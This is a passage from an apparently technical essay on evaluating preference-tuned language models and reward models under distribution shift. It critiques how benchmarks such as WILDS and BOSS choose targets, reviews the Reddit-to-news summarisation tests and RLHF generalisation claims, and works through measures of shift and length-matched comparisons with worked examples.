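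They also wanted evidence that the shift itself lowered performance, since the target might simply be harder. For example, one task is to find wheat heads in photos of fields, and densely planted wheat is difficult for any model. So they trained a second model on a mixture that included fields from the target regions and tested both models on the same photos. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so the gap is due to missing training data rather than the density of the wheat. Their main results use this control for only four of the ten datasets because it requires plenty of labelled data from the target.

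Koh and colleagues rejected a dataset of police stops in New York for the same reason. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian was carrying a weapon, and accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and locations. But training specifically on the groups with the worst results didn't help, so the shift wasn't the cause of the differences. They suspect the data for those groups was noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

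In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023), Yuan, Chen and colleagues criticised earlier researchers for picking datasets by popularity. To build BOSS, their benchmark for language tasks, they start with a large and varied source dataset, allow at most one dataset from each kind of text source, and favour target datasets with low semantic similarity to the source dataset. Among the remaining candidates, they prefer the one on which the performance of a model trained on the source dataset drops most.

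For sentiment analysis, Yuan and colleagues used a set of Amazon reviews as the source. They measured similarity between datasets by turning each text into a vector with a model called SimCSE, averaging the vectors in each dataset, and taking the cosine between the averages. They also trained T5-large, a mid-sized language model, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on every candidate dataset.

| Dataset | Similarity to Amazon | Average length of a test text | Labels | T5-large accuracy (%) | Used as a target |
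|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (source) | 100 | 55 | 3 | 90.9 | – |
| DSC, product reviews | 86.0 | 130 | 2 | 95.6 | No |
| DynaSent, adversarial sentences | 57.3 | 14 | 3 | 47.4 | Yes |
| Yelp, reviews | 49.2 | 132 | 3 | 89.3 | No |
| IMDb, film reviews | 36.7 | 229 | 2 | 92.7 | No |
| SST, sentences from film reviews | 33.7 | 19 | 3 | 75.2 | Yes |
| SemEval, tweets | 24.7 | 20 | 3 | 49.9 | Yes |

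Similarity predicts the drop in accuracy poorly here. DynaSent is the second most similar candidate and has the lowest accuracy, while T5-large did better on the dissimilar IMDb than on Amazon itself. Text length separates the datasets completely, with accuracy above 89% on all the long texts and at most 75% on all the short ones.

The two sets of film reviews, IMDb and SST, are about equally far from Amazon, and Yuan and colleagues chose SST because its similarity was slightly lower and the drop larger. But IMDb has no neutral reviews, and SST consists of single sentences, which give a classifier less information. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with no Amazon training and no examples, scored 77.0% on SST, barely more than T5-large, and 74.5% on DynaSent, where T5-large scored 47.4%. This suggests much of SST's apparent drop is ordinary difficulty, whereas much of DynaSent's has to do with T5-large.

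BOSS does not require its target datasets to contain text that someone might use a model on. Four of its fifteen targets are adversarial datasets, and GPT-3 generated the text of two more. These six may be good stress tests, but scores on them are weak evidence about how a model would perform in any particular deployment.

Later researchers often adopt such choices without the reasoning behind them. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) keeps BOSS's sentiment splits and justifies them by their low similarity to Amazon, which is a weak justification for DynaSent. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its two benchmarks are out of distribution for the models it tests.

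### Choosing a target because models fail on it

Both benchmarks required or favoured a drop in performance, which makes their headline results partly circular. If researchers keep only the datasets on which a baseline does badly, they can't cite its bad results as evidence that shifts usually reduce performance. Koh and colleagues tried shifts over time and across product categories in Amazon reviews, and over time and across users in Yelp reviews. Many of these caused only modest drops, so they left those out. They also left out a test of object recognition in driving photos, which showed no substantial drop across users, weather or locations. They report these exclusions, but readers who see only the ten finished datasets will overestimate how much shifts usually reduce performance.

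Choosing a target because performance drops sharply on it also biases comparisons between methods. Suppose A and B are equally robust: across plausible targets, each has an average drop of 10 points with a standard deviation of 6, and the correlation between their drops is 0.5. An evaluator samples ten targets at random and keeps the one with A's largest drop. If the drops are normally distributed, A's expected drop on that target is about 19 points and B's is about 15, so B looks more robust when it isn't. Testing on fresh prompts from the same target won't fix this, because A's drop there really is large.

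Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, conclude that keeping only the examples a model gets wrong can produce a test that is hard only for one existing class of models. Their evidence comes from ImageNet-A, a test set for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. ImageNet-A contains only new photos that one network, ResNet-50, misclassified. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 performed near chance on it, but among stronger ones, each extra point on ordinary ImageNet photos brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Something similar happened with Swag, a filtered test of common sense for language models. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59%, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later, BERT reached 86%.

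The practice continues with newer tools. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) used a search algorithm to select test regions from 40 tabular datasets, using learner models to make the regions progressively harder. Their own model's performance fell less than that of LightGBM, a popular decision-tree method. Such a comparison is less fair if the learners tend to fail in the same places as one of the compared models, because the search then favors regions where that model does badly.

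Benchmark builders have good reason to leave out targets on which no method loses performance. Such targets take up limited room without showing which method is more robust, and Yuan and colleagues add that easy targets lead people to overestimate robustness. But a drop in one baseline's performance doesn't reliably predict whether a target will separate methods. All ten WILDS datasets have large performance gaps, yet three training methods designed to handle shifts mostly did no better than standard training. The exception was the toxic-comment dataset, where one of them raised accuracy for the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

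A shift can also severely reduce the tuned model's performance without affecting the baseline's. Before reinforcement learning, Barzdukas and colleagues' model did about equally well under both labels. An evaluator who required a drop in that baseline would have excluded label B and missed the tuned model's collapse.

To compare methods, the evaluator should fix the list of candidate target distributions using only evidence about how the models are used. If the list is too long, the evaluator can use a model from outside the comparison to help shorten it, but should also report the performance gaps on the discarded targets. For a deployment decision, there is no reason to select targets by how much performance drops. A newsroom, for example, needs to know how well a summariser works on its articles, even if it works well.

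### Does robustness to synthetic shifts carry over?

Adding typos to a thousand prompts is far easier than finding a thousand new users, but this shortcut is only worthwhile if models that withstand the typos also withstand changes that occur on their own. Taori and colleagues ran the best-known test of this idea, evaluating 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing images, for example by adding noise, blur or simulated fog.

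Better classifiers tend to do better on every test set, so raw accuracy exaggerates how much robustness carries over. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ to ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted test set from accuracy on the standard one. They define a model's effective robustness as the amount by which it beats that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

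Suppose a model scores 90% on the standard test set and 76% on the shifted one. If ordinary models that score 90% on the standard set usually score 78% on the shifted one, the model's effective robustness is −2 points, even if it scores higher on the shifted set than most weaker models.

The natural shift in their main comparison was ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set by Recht and colleagues. Robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variance. For adversarial attacks, tiny changes computed to fool a network, the correlation was −0.05. Most robustness techniques gave no benefit on natural shifts. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but at best it only reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

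Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were an exception, beating the prediction by 6.7 and 4.9 points on two tests of consistency between neighbouring video frames. On average, though, this training lowered accuracy under the shift, by 8.5 and 0.7 points for ResNet-50 networks. A more useful exception was DeepAugment, which trains on synthetically transformed images and beat the prediction by 11.2 points on a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Koh and colleagues also cite work in which training with artificial blur helped on photos with real blur. So training on a synthetic change can sometimes help with a natural one. But Taori and colleagues found no measure of robustness to synthetic shifts that consistently predicted robustness to natural ones, although some, such as robustness to blur or to changes in brightness, were better predictors than others.

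There is less evidence for language models. Taori and colleagues cite a study by Belinkov and Bisk that compared natural and synthetic changes to single words and also found limited transfer. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, calls the link between the two kinds of robustness relatively underexplored. Later work has mostly studied only one kind. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) adopts the same distinction but examines only natural shifts. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) does the same, arguing that challenge sets help with diagnosis but don't show how robust models are "in the wild". Li and colleagues end their survey by stressing the gap between adversarial robustness and realistic evaluation.

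It is unclear whether the ImageNet result holds for preference-tuned models, but it would be odd to assume that it doesn't. Someone who tests with artificial typos should therefore claim robustness only to artificial typos, unless they also show results on messages that people actually mistyped.

### Finding a target in records of use

The best evidence that a shift is realistic comes from the product's own log. An evaluator can draw a random sample of conversations, sort them by topic, language and length, and compare the shares with those in the preference data. Any kind of prompt that is common in the log but scarce in the preference data is a candidate shift to test, and its share of the sample estimates how often it occurs in use.

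Teams without a product have to use other people's logs. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their transcripts. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots. The prompts in both are real, but people testing a chatbot ask it riddles and trick questions that a paying customer might not ask.

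Published usage studies report how much use each kind of task accounts for, and an evaluator can use these shares to weight a test set, though the studies don't supply prompts to test on. The weights depend heavily on which study the evaluator chooses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found that about 4% of messages concerned programming, while *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025) put about 37% of Claude conversations in computing and mathematical occupations. The studies use different categories and units, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but these differences probably don't explain a ninefold gap. No single set of shares describes all chatbot users, so an evaluator should look for figures from a product like their own.

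Privacy limits how evaluators can use logs. Customers mention their addresses, illnesses and bank details, and many never agreed to let a researcher read their messages. Chatterji and colleagues used automated classifiers to label the messages so that no researcher needed to see them. Evaluators can also remove personal details, but this changes the prompts. A support assistant that receives "[ORDER NUMBER]" in place of a number may ask for the number again, and a judge may mark it down for asking. An evaluator who redacts the target data needs to redact the source data in the same way. Users who opt out don't appear in the log, and they may well be the ones with the most sensitive questions.

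Logs also go out of date, partly because people learn what an assistant can do and change what they ask. Koh and colleagues restricted WILDS to cases in which the data don't depend on the model, which excludes this kind of change. The problem is worse within a conversation, because a customer's third message responds to the old model's second answer, which the new model might never have given. Using only opening messages avoids this but ignores everything that happens later. Developers who replay production conversations for safety tests face the same choice.

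Splitting a log by date is the simplest way to get a realistic target. The developer trains on conversations up to some day, and the evaluator tests on later ones. Every deployed model faces this shift. New text can repeat old text, and customers ask the same questions every month, so Yuan and colleagues go a little too far in calling this the only confirmed shift for large language models. Their reason is that any older public text may have been in the pretraining data. The cutoff has to be later than the data for every training stage, including the last preference labels. Repeating the split at several past dates shows how large the change usually is. It may be small, as it often was for the Amazon and Yelp reviews.

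### Two targets for a customer-support assistant

A hypothetical electronics retailer has tuned an assistant on preference pairs from its January to September customer chats, as judged by its support agents. On chats from the same months that were not used in tuning, the assistant's win rate against the agents' own replies is about 61%. One evaluator proposes testing it on all the chats from October. Another proposes testing it on complaints about late deliveries, after finding that an SFT baseline lost more on those than on any of nine other topics. The table scores both proposals from 0 to 2 on each question.

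| Question | October chats | Late-delivery complaints only |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable use | 2: the retailer's own customers | 2: the retailer's own customers |
| Frequency | 2: each month brings new chats | 1: complaints come in daily, but always among other chats |
| Competent judges | 2: agents agree on 80% of pairs, as on the source | 1: agents agree on 70%, because they differ over compensation |
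| Typical size | 1: like most earlier months, but milder than December | 0: complaints are 10% of chats in the training months and were 35% last December |
| Chosen blind | 2: the evaluator fixed the month before training | 0: the evaluator picked the baseline's worst topic |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because if the agents couldn't judge the responses at all, the test would be useless whatever its other merits. The October chats are the better basis for deciding whether to launch in an ordinary month, but the retailer could learn little from them about Christmas.

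The second proposal can be repaired. Suppose the assistant wins 48% of the time on late-delivery complaints and 62% on everything else. The complaints-only test then shows a gap of about 13 points. With complaints at their December share, the overall win rate would be

$$0.35 \times 48\% + 0.65 \times 62\% = 57.1\%$$

The figure is 60.6% with the usual 10% share, so the December shift lowers it by 3.5 points. This assumes that complaints in December are like those in other months, but customers whose presents haven't arrived may be angrier. Chats from last December would be a useful check on this.

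A gap of 3.5 points is much harder to measure than one of 13. The evaluator needs roughly 1,600 chats from the source and as many from the target for the smaller gap to be twice its standard error. A 200-chat test could not distinguish it from sampling noise.

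## Changing the prompts

Few researchers can sample from a retailer's chat log, so most build a prompt shift from two public datasets. The most common pair is Reddit posts for training and news articles for testing.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

The pairing of TL;DR with CNN/Daily Mail goes back to 2020, when Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. They trained models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts summarized by their own writers, and on human preferences between summaries of those posts. They then tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The models had seen news articles only in pretraining, but their summaries were nearly as good as human-written ones.

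*Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's web page on the same work, reports that labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, and that the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the human references when the researchers controlled for length. Length matters because a very short summary has to leave out more of a long article, and raters may or may not mark it down for that. OpenAI concluded that the models had learned something general about summarising, rather than something specific to Reddit.

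Three years later, Rafailov and colleagues used the same articles more narrowly, to compare DPO with PPO after a change of prompts. GPT-4 judged each policy's summaries against the reference summaries. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one.

| Method | Reddit posts, temperature 0 | News articles, temperature 0 | News articles, temperature 0.25 |
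|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | about 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | about 57% | 26% | 23% |

DPO's lead over PPO grew from about 4 points on Reddit posts to 10 on news articles, but both policies lost to the human summaries of the articles most of the time. Rafailov and colleagues chose the two temperatures by their results on Reddit posts. This was the right choice, because tuning on the news articles would have turned them into training data. They call the result initial evidence that DPO can generalise about as well as PPO, and one trained policy per method doesn't support a much stronger claim.

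In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared three methods on the same base model, LLaMA 7B, to find out which stage of training makes a model robust. The first was SFT alone. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), by which they mean a reward model followed by PPO. In the third, best-of-N, the SFT model generates 16 responses and the reward model selects one. Best-of-N uses the reward model without training the SFT model further, so comparing it with RLHF helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of the reinforcement learning.

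Best-of-N beat RLHF, and RLHF beat SFT, on both Reddit posts and news articles. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, and the drop was the same for SFT and best-of-N. The paper shows these win rates as bar charts without values, so readers can't calculate the exact differences. Kirk and colleagues infer from the matching drops that the reward model was about as good at picking summaries of news as of Reddit posts. If it had been worse on news, best-of-N should have lost more than SFT.

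The reward model's accuracy fits this. It agreed with human labels on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. But raters also agreed with each other less often on news, on about 66% of pairs against 70% for Reddit. The best possible accuracy, calculated from those agreement rates, is 82% on Reddit and 78% on news. That maximum fell by about 3 points before rounding, and the reward model's accuracy fell by about 4.

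### A judge that agrees with people can still get the gap wrong

Kirk and colleagues also checked GPT-4's verdicts against human ones on 25 prompts from each dataset. The gaps in the last column follow from the exact figures they published for this small sample.

| Policy and judge | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, judged by GPT-4 | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
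| SFT, judged by people | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| RLHF, judged by GPT-4 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| RLHF, judged by people | 48% | 30% | 18 points |

RLHF is the more robust method according to GPT-4, but the human raters' verdicts favor SFT. Most of this disagreement is probably noise, because 8% of 25 is two summaries, and GPT-4 found similar gaps for both methods in the full test. Kirk and colleagues read the table as showing good agreement, which is right for single comparisons, where GPT-4 and the raters agreed between 69% and 74% of the time in all four cells. But a judge can agree with people at that rate on both datasets and still be harsher than they are on one of them. An evaluator who wants to report a gap should compare the judge's gap with the human one, on many more than 25 prompts.

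Evaluations using the same two datasets have produced very different results. Stiennon and colleagues' human labellers found the transferred summaries nearly as good as the references, while GPT-4 preferred the references to Rafailov and colleagues' PPO summaries about three-quarters of the time. The two studies used different policies, judges, scoring methods and treatments of length. Reporting only that a model was tested on CNN/DailyMail is therefore less informative than it appears.

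### What changes between the two datasets

The authors describe the shift as a change of domain, but at least six things change at once.

| Attribute | Reddit TL;DR | CNN/DailyMail | Part of what the authors wanted to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Personal matters: about 60% of posts come from one forum on relationships | Current events | Yes |
| Register | Informal, usually in the first person | Edited news prose | Yes |
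| Length of the prompt | Median of 245 words | More than twice as long as Reddit posts | Perhaps |
| Style of the reference summary | The poster's own, often a single sentence | Several highlights from the article | No |
| Quality of the reference summary | Uneven, since anyone can post | Probably more even, since professionals wrote it | No |
| Agreement between raters | About 70% | About 66% | No |

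Kirk and colleagues say the test shows whether a model has learned the more general skill of summarisation and can apply it in a very different domain, and OpenAI's conclusion implies the same aim. Topic and register are the right things to change to test that claim. Length is harder to decide, because someone who can summarise should manage a longer text, but a researcher interested in new subject matter wouldn't want length to change at the same time. The win rates on news also depend partly on whether journalists write better summaries than Reddit users, which nobody wanted to test.

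Researchers have kept using this pair partly for good reasons. Stiennon and colleagues released human comparisons for both datasets, so Kirk and colleagues could check their reward model and their judge on news without hiring a large group of raters. The task also stays the same, which is rare for two datasets that different people collected. TL;DR is also a standard training set. For example, Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained on it to test a new tuning method in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*.

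None of these reasons concerns how people would use the summariser. The only reason Rafailov and colleagues give for choosing news articles is that they are a different distribution. Most of the reuse is probably due to convenience and precedent. That is tolerable when a paper compares methods, because a shared test lets readers compare papers. It becomes a problem when the pair is the only shift in a paper and the conclusion is about generalisation in general.

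### Does the advantage of RLHF grow with the shift?

Kirk and colleagues went beyond the one pair. For instruction following, they used SFT, reward and RLHF models from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for preference-tuning research. The SFT model had been trained on answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, which also generated the reference answers for the tests.

They used one source test set and two target test sets. For the source set, they generated new prompts by the same procedure as the training prompts, so that AlpacaFarm's developers could not have trained or selected a model on them. This was a careful choice, since developers may have used a published test set to decide which model to release. The first target, AlpacaEval, collects prompts from several public instruction and dialogue datasets. For the second, they used text-davinci-003 to write "sequential instructions",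 which ask for several related steps in one prompt.

The appendix includes the request used to generate the tasks. It specifies 20 tasks at a time, in English, with varied verbs. Each task must consist of steps that relate to earlier steps and be answerable in under 100 words. One resulting task is to summarize the history of the Cold War, then describe its outcome, then explain its significance today. Another is to list items in a first aid kit and give the reason for each, which is hardly more sequential than an ordinary instruction.

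RLHF had the highest win rate on all three sets, followed by best-of-N and then SFT. The three methods had about equal gaps on AlpacaEval. But when GPT-4 compared the methods directly, RLHF and best-of-N each did about 3.5 points better against SFT on AlpacaEval than on the source set. RLHF had a much smaller gap than SFT on the sequential instructions.

In their abstract, Kirk and colleagues say RLHF generalises better than SFT, particularly as the shift becomes larger. Their conference slides summarise this as a larger generalisation gap for SFT. But in the discussion section, they call the results mixed once source performance is taken into account, with RLHF similar to SFT or slightly worse on the less difficult shifts. The evidence fits the discussion better than the abstract. RLHF had a clearly smaller gap on one of three targets, and on another its advantage appeared only in the direct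 comparison. On the third, news summarisation, which they describe as a difficult shift, the gaps were similar.

A trend also requires ordering the targets by their distance from the source, which Kirk and colleagues never measured. They call AlpacaEval easier and the sequential instructions harder, and their charts place the sequential instructions further along an arrow labelled "More OOD". If they based this order on how badly the models did, the claim is partly circular. Ordering the targets by how different their prompts are could easily reverse it. Kirk and colleagues made the sequential instructions with a small variation on the procedure behind the source prompts, while AlpacaEval's prompts came from half a dozen unrelated projects, so the sequential set may well be closer to the source in wording and style.

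They also say their test sets induce realistic shifts, which is plausible for AlpacaEval. People do send chatbots requests with several steps, but a language model wrote the ones in the sequential set, and no usage data show how often people send such requests or what real ones look like. The result on the sequential set is still interesting, because the set is a reasonable stress test of one ability.

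Some of RLHF's advantage on multi-step prompts may instead come from the length of its answers. Kirk and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that RLHF models tend to write longer outputs, and a longer answer has more room to cover every step.

The paper also reports that RLHF made a model's responses to the same prompt far more alike. In a second set of experiments, the largest model's score for varied wording across repeated responses fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF. One response per prompt therefore represents an RLHF policy fairly well, but an SFT policy's win rate depends more on which response is sampled, so an evaluator should sample several per prompt.

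### Background shift and semantic shift

Wording and required steps are different kinds of change, and research on text classifiers has names for them. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text $x$ into semantic features $\phi_s(x)$, which depend on the label $y$, and background features $\phi_b(x)$, which don't:

$$p(\phi_b(x)\mid y) = p(\phi_b(x)), \qquad p(\phi_s(x)\mid y) \neq p(\phi_s(x))$$

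A background shift mainly changes features that don't determine the label. If a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews, "movie" becomes "book", but "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise. A semantic shift changes the features that do determine the label, as when a flight-booking system receives a request about meal vouchers and its training data had no such category. The definition treats the two sets of features as independent, but Arora and colleagues accept that both often shift together, and they classify each case by the larger change.

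Preference data have no such categories, but the distinction between semantic and background shifts still applies if "semantic" means whatever makes one response better than another. For a summariser, whether a post is about a dog or a car is background. In the sequential instructions, the number of steps is semantic because a response that skips one is worse. The shift from Reddit to news is mostly background but partly semantic, since a good summary of news may have to name who made a claim.

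An evaluator testing whether a preference carried over should say which kind of change the test contains. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, classifiers often handled background shifts well. Doing well under such a shift shows that a policy isn't tied to the vocabulary of its training prompts, but it doesn't show whether the policy can respond well when the prompt asks for something different.

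### Measuring the size of a prompt shift

Three measures are cheap enough for almost any evaluation, and all of them can mislead.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The evaluator fine-tunes a small model on source prompts and computes, for a prompt of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words),

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

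Dividing by $T$ keeps prompts from looking unusual just because they are long. Arora and colleagues compared perplexity with a classifier's confidence as ways to spot target texts. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random target text as more unusual than a random source text, so guessing scores 50%. Perplexity did better on 11 of 12 background shifts. For instance, it scored 98.7% and confidence 57.5% when the source was film reviews and the target was Yelp's business reviews. Confidence did better on both semantic shifts. It scored 78.9% and perplexity 60.2% when the target was news categories absent from training.

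Perplexity would probably detect the move from Reddit to news but could miss a change in what the prompts ask for. Repetition also makes it misleadingly low, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Confidence has no direct equivalent for prompts alone. The closest measure is how far a reward model's preference probability is from one half, which also requires a pair of responses.

Yuan and colleagues picked datasets for BOSS using embedding similarity, which compares the average embedding of each dataset. Two datasets can have a similarity of 1 by this measure even when their prompts differ. Suppose all the source prompts have the embedding $(1, 0)$, half the target prompts have $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the other half have $(0.6, -0.8)$. The target average is $(0.6, 0)$, which points in the same direction as the source average, so the cosine similarity is 1. But each target prompt has a similarity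 of only 0.6 to the source prompts. Averaging the similarities between individual prompts, or comparing each target prompt with its nearest source prompts, avoids this mistake.

The third measure is a classifier trained to tell source prompts from target prompts. If it can't do better than guessing on prompts held out from its training, then the features it can detect haven't changed much. But it nearly always does better than guessing. Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only word counts, and it scored at least 96.7% on every background shift, regardless of how much the shift affected the task model. The table gives four of these pairs. SST-2 and IMDb are datasets of film reviews, and SNLI and RTE are datasets for natural language inference.

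| Source → target | AUROC of the source-versus-target classifier | Task accuracy on target minus source |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Yelp | 99.8% | +0.6 points |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 100.0% | −6.3 points |
| SNLI → RTE | 99.8% | −22.6 points |
| RTE → SNLI | 99.7% | +6.9 points |

In the last two rows, a model trained on SNLI does far worse on RTE, while one trained on RTE does better on SNLI. Symmetric measures, including this distance and cosine similarity, can't predict this difference because they give the same value in both directions.

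A high score can also have a trivial cause. Many CNN stories open with "(CNN)", which is all a classifier needs to recognise them. It helps to list the words the classifier relies on most and strip out formatting before trusting the score. Prompts can also look ordinary by the measures used and still cause failures. Arora and colleagues found that both perplexity and confidence mostly failed to flag examples from challenge datasets, which researchers write to expose a model's weaknesses.

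These measures are most useful for describing a shift and finding changes the evaluator didn't intend. They are weak predictors of how much performance will fall. A paper that orders its targets by the size of the shift should name the measure and apply it before anyone looks at the win rates.

### Changing one attribute at a time

In less famous experiments, Kirk and colleagues came closer to a controlled prompt shift. They split TL;DR itself in three ways and trained models from the open OPT family, with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on one side of each split. They trained on posts below the median length and tested on longer ones, trained on posts with more negative sentiment and tested on more positive ones, and trained on the relationships forum and tested on all the others. Every post came from Reddit with its writer's own summary, so none of the splits introduced journalists'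 writing or a new kind of reference.

Changing the forum or the sentiment made a negligible difference for the SFT models, but the length split was harder. This suggests that some of the loss on news articles may come from their length rather than their subject. The evidence is weak, because the posts all come from one website and the scores are average rewards, which aren't comparable between long and short posts. Two methods' gaps on the same split are still comparable, since any offset affects both equally.

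The general procedure takes four steps.

1. Fix the task. Write down what a good response is, in words that apply to source and target alike, and use them as the judge's instructions for both.
2. Choose the one attribute that the claim is about, such as topic or number of steps.
3. Hold the other attributes steady. Filter out prompts that have no counterpart on the other side, then match the rest on length, format, language and anything else likely to affect the score. Keep the same judge, and the same kind of reference response if possible.
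4. Measure the change. Compare the chosen attribute in source and target, then check that the matched attributes are now about equal. A source-versus-target classifier shows what else still differs.

Matching on attributes in the third step can remove what the evaluator wanted to test, because some attributes are part of the change itself. For example, legal questions contain legal terms, so filtering out every prompt with legal vocabulary would leave an unrealistic set of legal questions. The same four steps apply when a safety test varies the language or the category of harm.

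If the attribute comes in degrees, testing several levels is better than testing two. Arora and colleagues appended between 25 and 200 words of unrelated text to film reviews, taking the text from a different place for the target distribution. In another experiment, they moved news categories from the source distribution to the target distribution ten at a time. To test Kirk and colleagues' claim in a similar way, one could write versions of each task with one, two, three and four steps. If RLHF's advantage over SFT rose with every added step, that would be good evidence about the effect of the number of steps, but not about "larger shifts" in general, because a shift can be large in many ways.

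### Matching prompt length across two domains

The hypothetical summariser from earlier won 65% of its comparisons on forum posts and 47% on news articles. Suppose the evaluator repeats the test with 1,000 prompts from each source and gets the same overall win rates. The evaluator then sorts the prompts by word count to see how much of the 18-point gap is associated with length.

| Words in the prompt | Forum posts | Win rate | News articles | Win rate | Matched prompts from each |
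|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 450 | 70% | 50 | 60% | 50 |
| 200–399 | 400 | 63% | 200 | 55% | 200 |
| 400–599 | 150 | 55% | 300 | 49% | 150 |
| 600 or more | 0 | – | 450 | 41% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 65% | 1,000 | 47% | 400 |

In each row the evaluator takes as many prompts from each domain as the smaller group contains, which gives 400 forum posts and 400 articles with the same spread of lengths. The win rates on the matched sets are

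$$\frac{50\times 70 + 200\times 63 + 150\times 55}{400} = 60.9\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{50\times 60 + 200\times 55 + 150\times 49}{400} = 53.4\%$$

The gap shrinks from 18 points to 7.5, so length accounted for more than half of it. A paper that attributed all 18 points to a failure to generalise to news would have been wrong.

With 400 prompts on each side, the 95% interval for the matched gap runs from about 1 to 14 points. Instead of discarding prompts, the evaluator can keep all those under 600 words, compute the win rate in each row from all the prompts there, and apply the same weights of 50, 200 and 150. The estimate stays at 7.5 points and the interval narrows to roughly 2 to 13. Weighting by the forum's lengths would give a gap of 8.6 points, and weighting by the lengths of the articles under 600 words would give 7.1, so the choice of weights matters little here. When it matters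 more, the evaluator should report both gaps.

Prompts within a row can still differ in length, and narrower rows fix this if there are enough prompts to fill them. If long articles are cut to 400 words, the reference summary may mention facts from the removed text, and the judge would then penalise the model for omitting facts it never received. The 50 shortest articles also need checking, because news stories under 200 words are often bulletins rather than shorter versions of ordinary articles.

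Matching on prompt length doesn't change the references, so journalists' summaries may still account for some of the remaining 7.5 points. It also discards the 450 longest articles, because no forum post is long enough to compare them with. This loss is acceptable for a researcher asking whether the summariser can handle news as a subject. An editor should look at the discarded articles first, because they make up almost half of the newspaper's articles and the summariser wins only 41% of the time on them.

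## Changing the responses

Changing the responses needs less justification than changing the prompts, because preference tuning itself changes the responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the harder developers optimise the policy, the more its responses may differ from the ones people labelled. An evaluator who changes the prompts has to show that someone would send the new ones.

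This argument only covers test responses that resemble what the policy will write. A chat assistant's answers may grow longer during tuning, or use more headings and bullet points, but they probably won't contain many more misspelt words. Tuning also moves the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly, so scoring a bad response too high makes it more common, while scoring a good response too low takes away one way of answering well.

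### Explicit and implicit reward models

A policy tuned with DPO can also score responses, using $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the DPO loss. Researchers call a policy used this way an implicit reward model, and call an ordinary reward model an explicit one. Lin and colleagues trained both kinds on the same preference data and measured how often each picked the preferred response.

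Their test on a mixture of shifts used three base models, three random seeds and six datasets, three of them for training. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the in-distribution comparisons and over 90% of the shifted ones. Under shift, it led by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

The explicit models won 90% of the comparisons, but their lead was only about 3 points. Averaged over the nine combinations of base model and training set, their accuracy fell from about 77% to 66%, and the implicit models' accuracy fell from about 77% to 63%, so most of the loss was common to both. The loss also didn't come purely from new prompts and responses, because GPT-4 had labelled two of the six datasets and people had labelled the other four.

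The controlled setting was meant to separate these changes. For the response shift, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama 3 after several rounds of DPO generated new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using UltraFeedback's protocol. The explicit model did better on these pairs and on the news summaries used for the prompt shift.

This design keeps the prompts the same and the judge nearly the same, but it probably changes the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair. UltraFeedback compares answers from several models, so one is often clearly better. If each new pair comes from a single Llama model, as the names of the test sets suggest, the two answers will usually be closer in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller picks the truly better response only 62% of the time when the scores differ by half a point, so even a perfect reward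 model would lose accuracy on the closer pairs. The ranking of the two kinds of model is more reliable than the size of the drop in accuracy, since both kinds judged the same pairs.

The controlled tests also used only one base model, Gemma-2B, and responses from a different model family. They are a fair test of reusing a Gemma reward model to train a Llama policy, but they are less informative about a Gemma policy drifting from its own starting point. The two sets of responses also don't show a policy before and after preference tuning. Lin and colleagues label the first set "SFT", but Meta had already preference-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct before releasing it.

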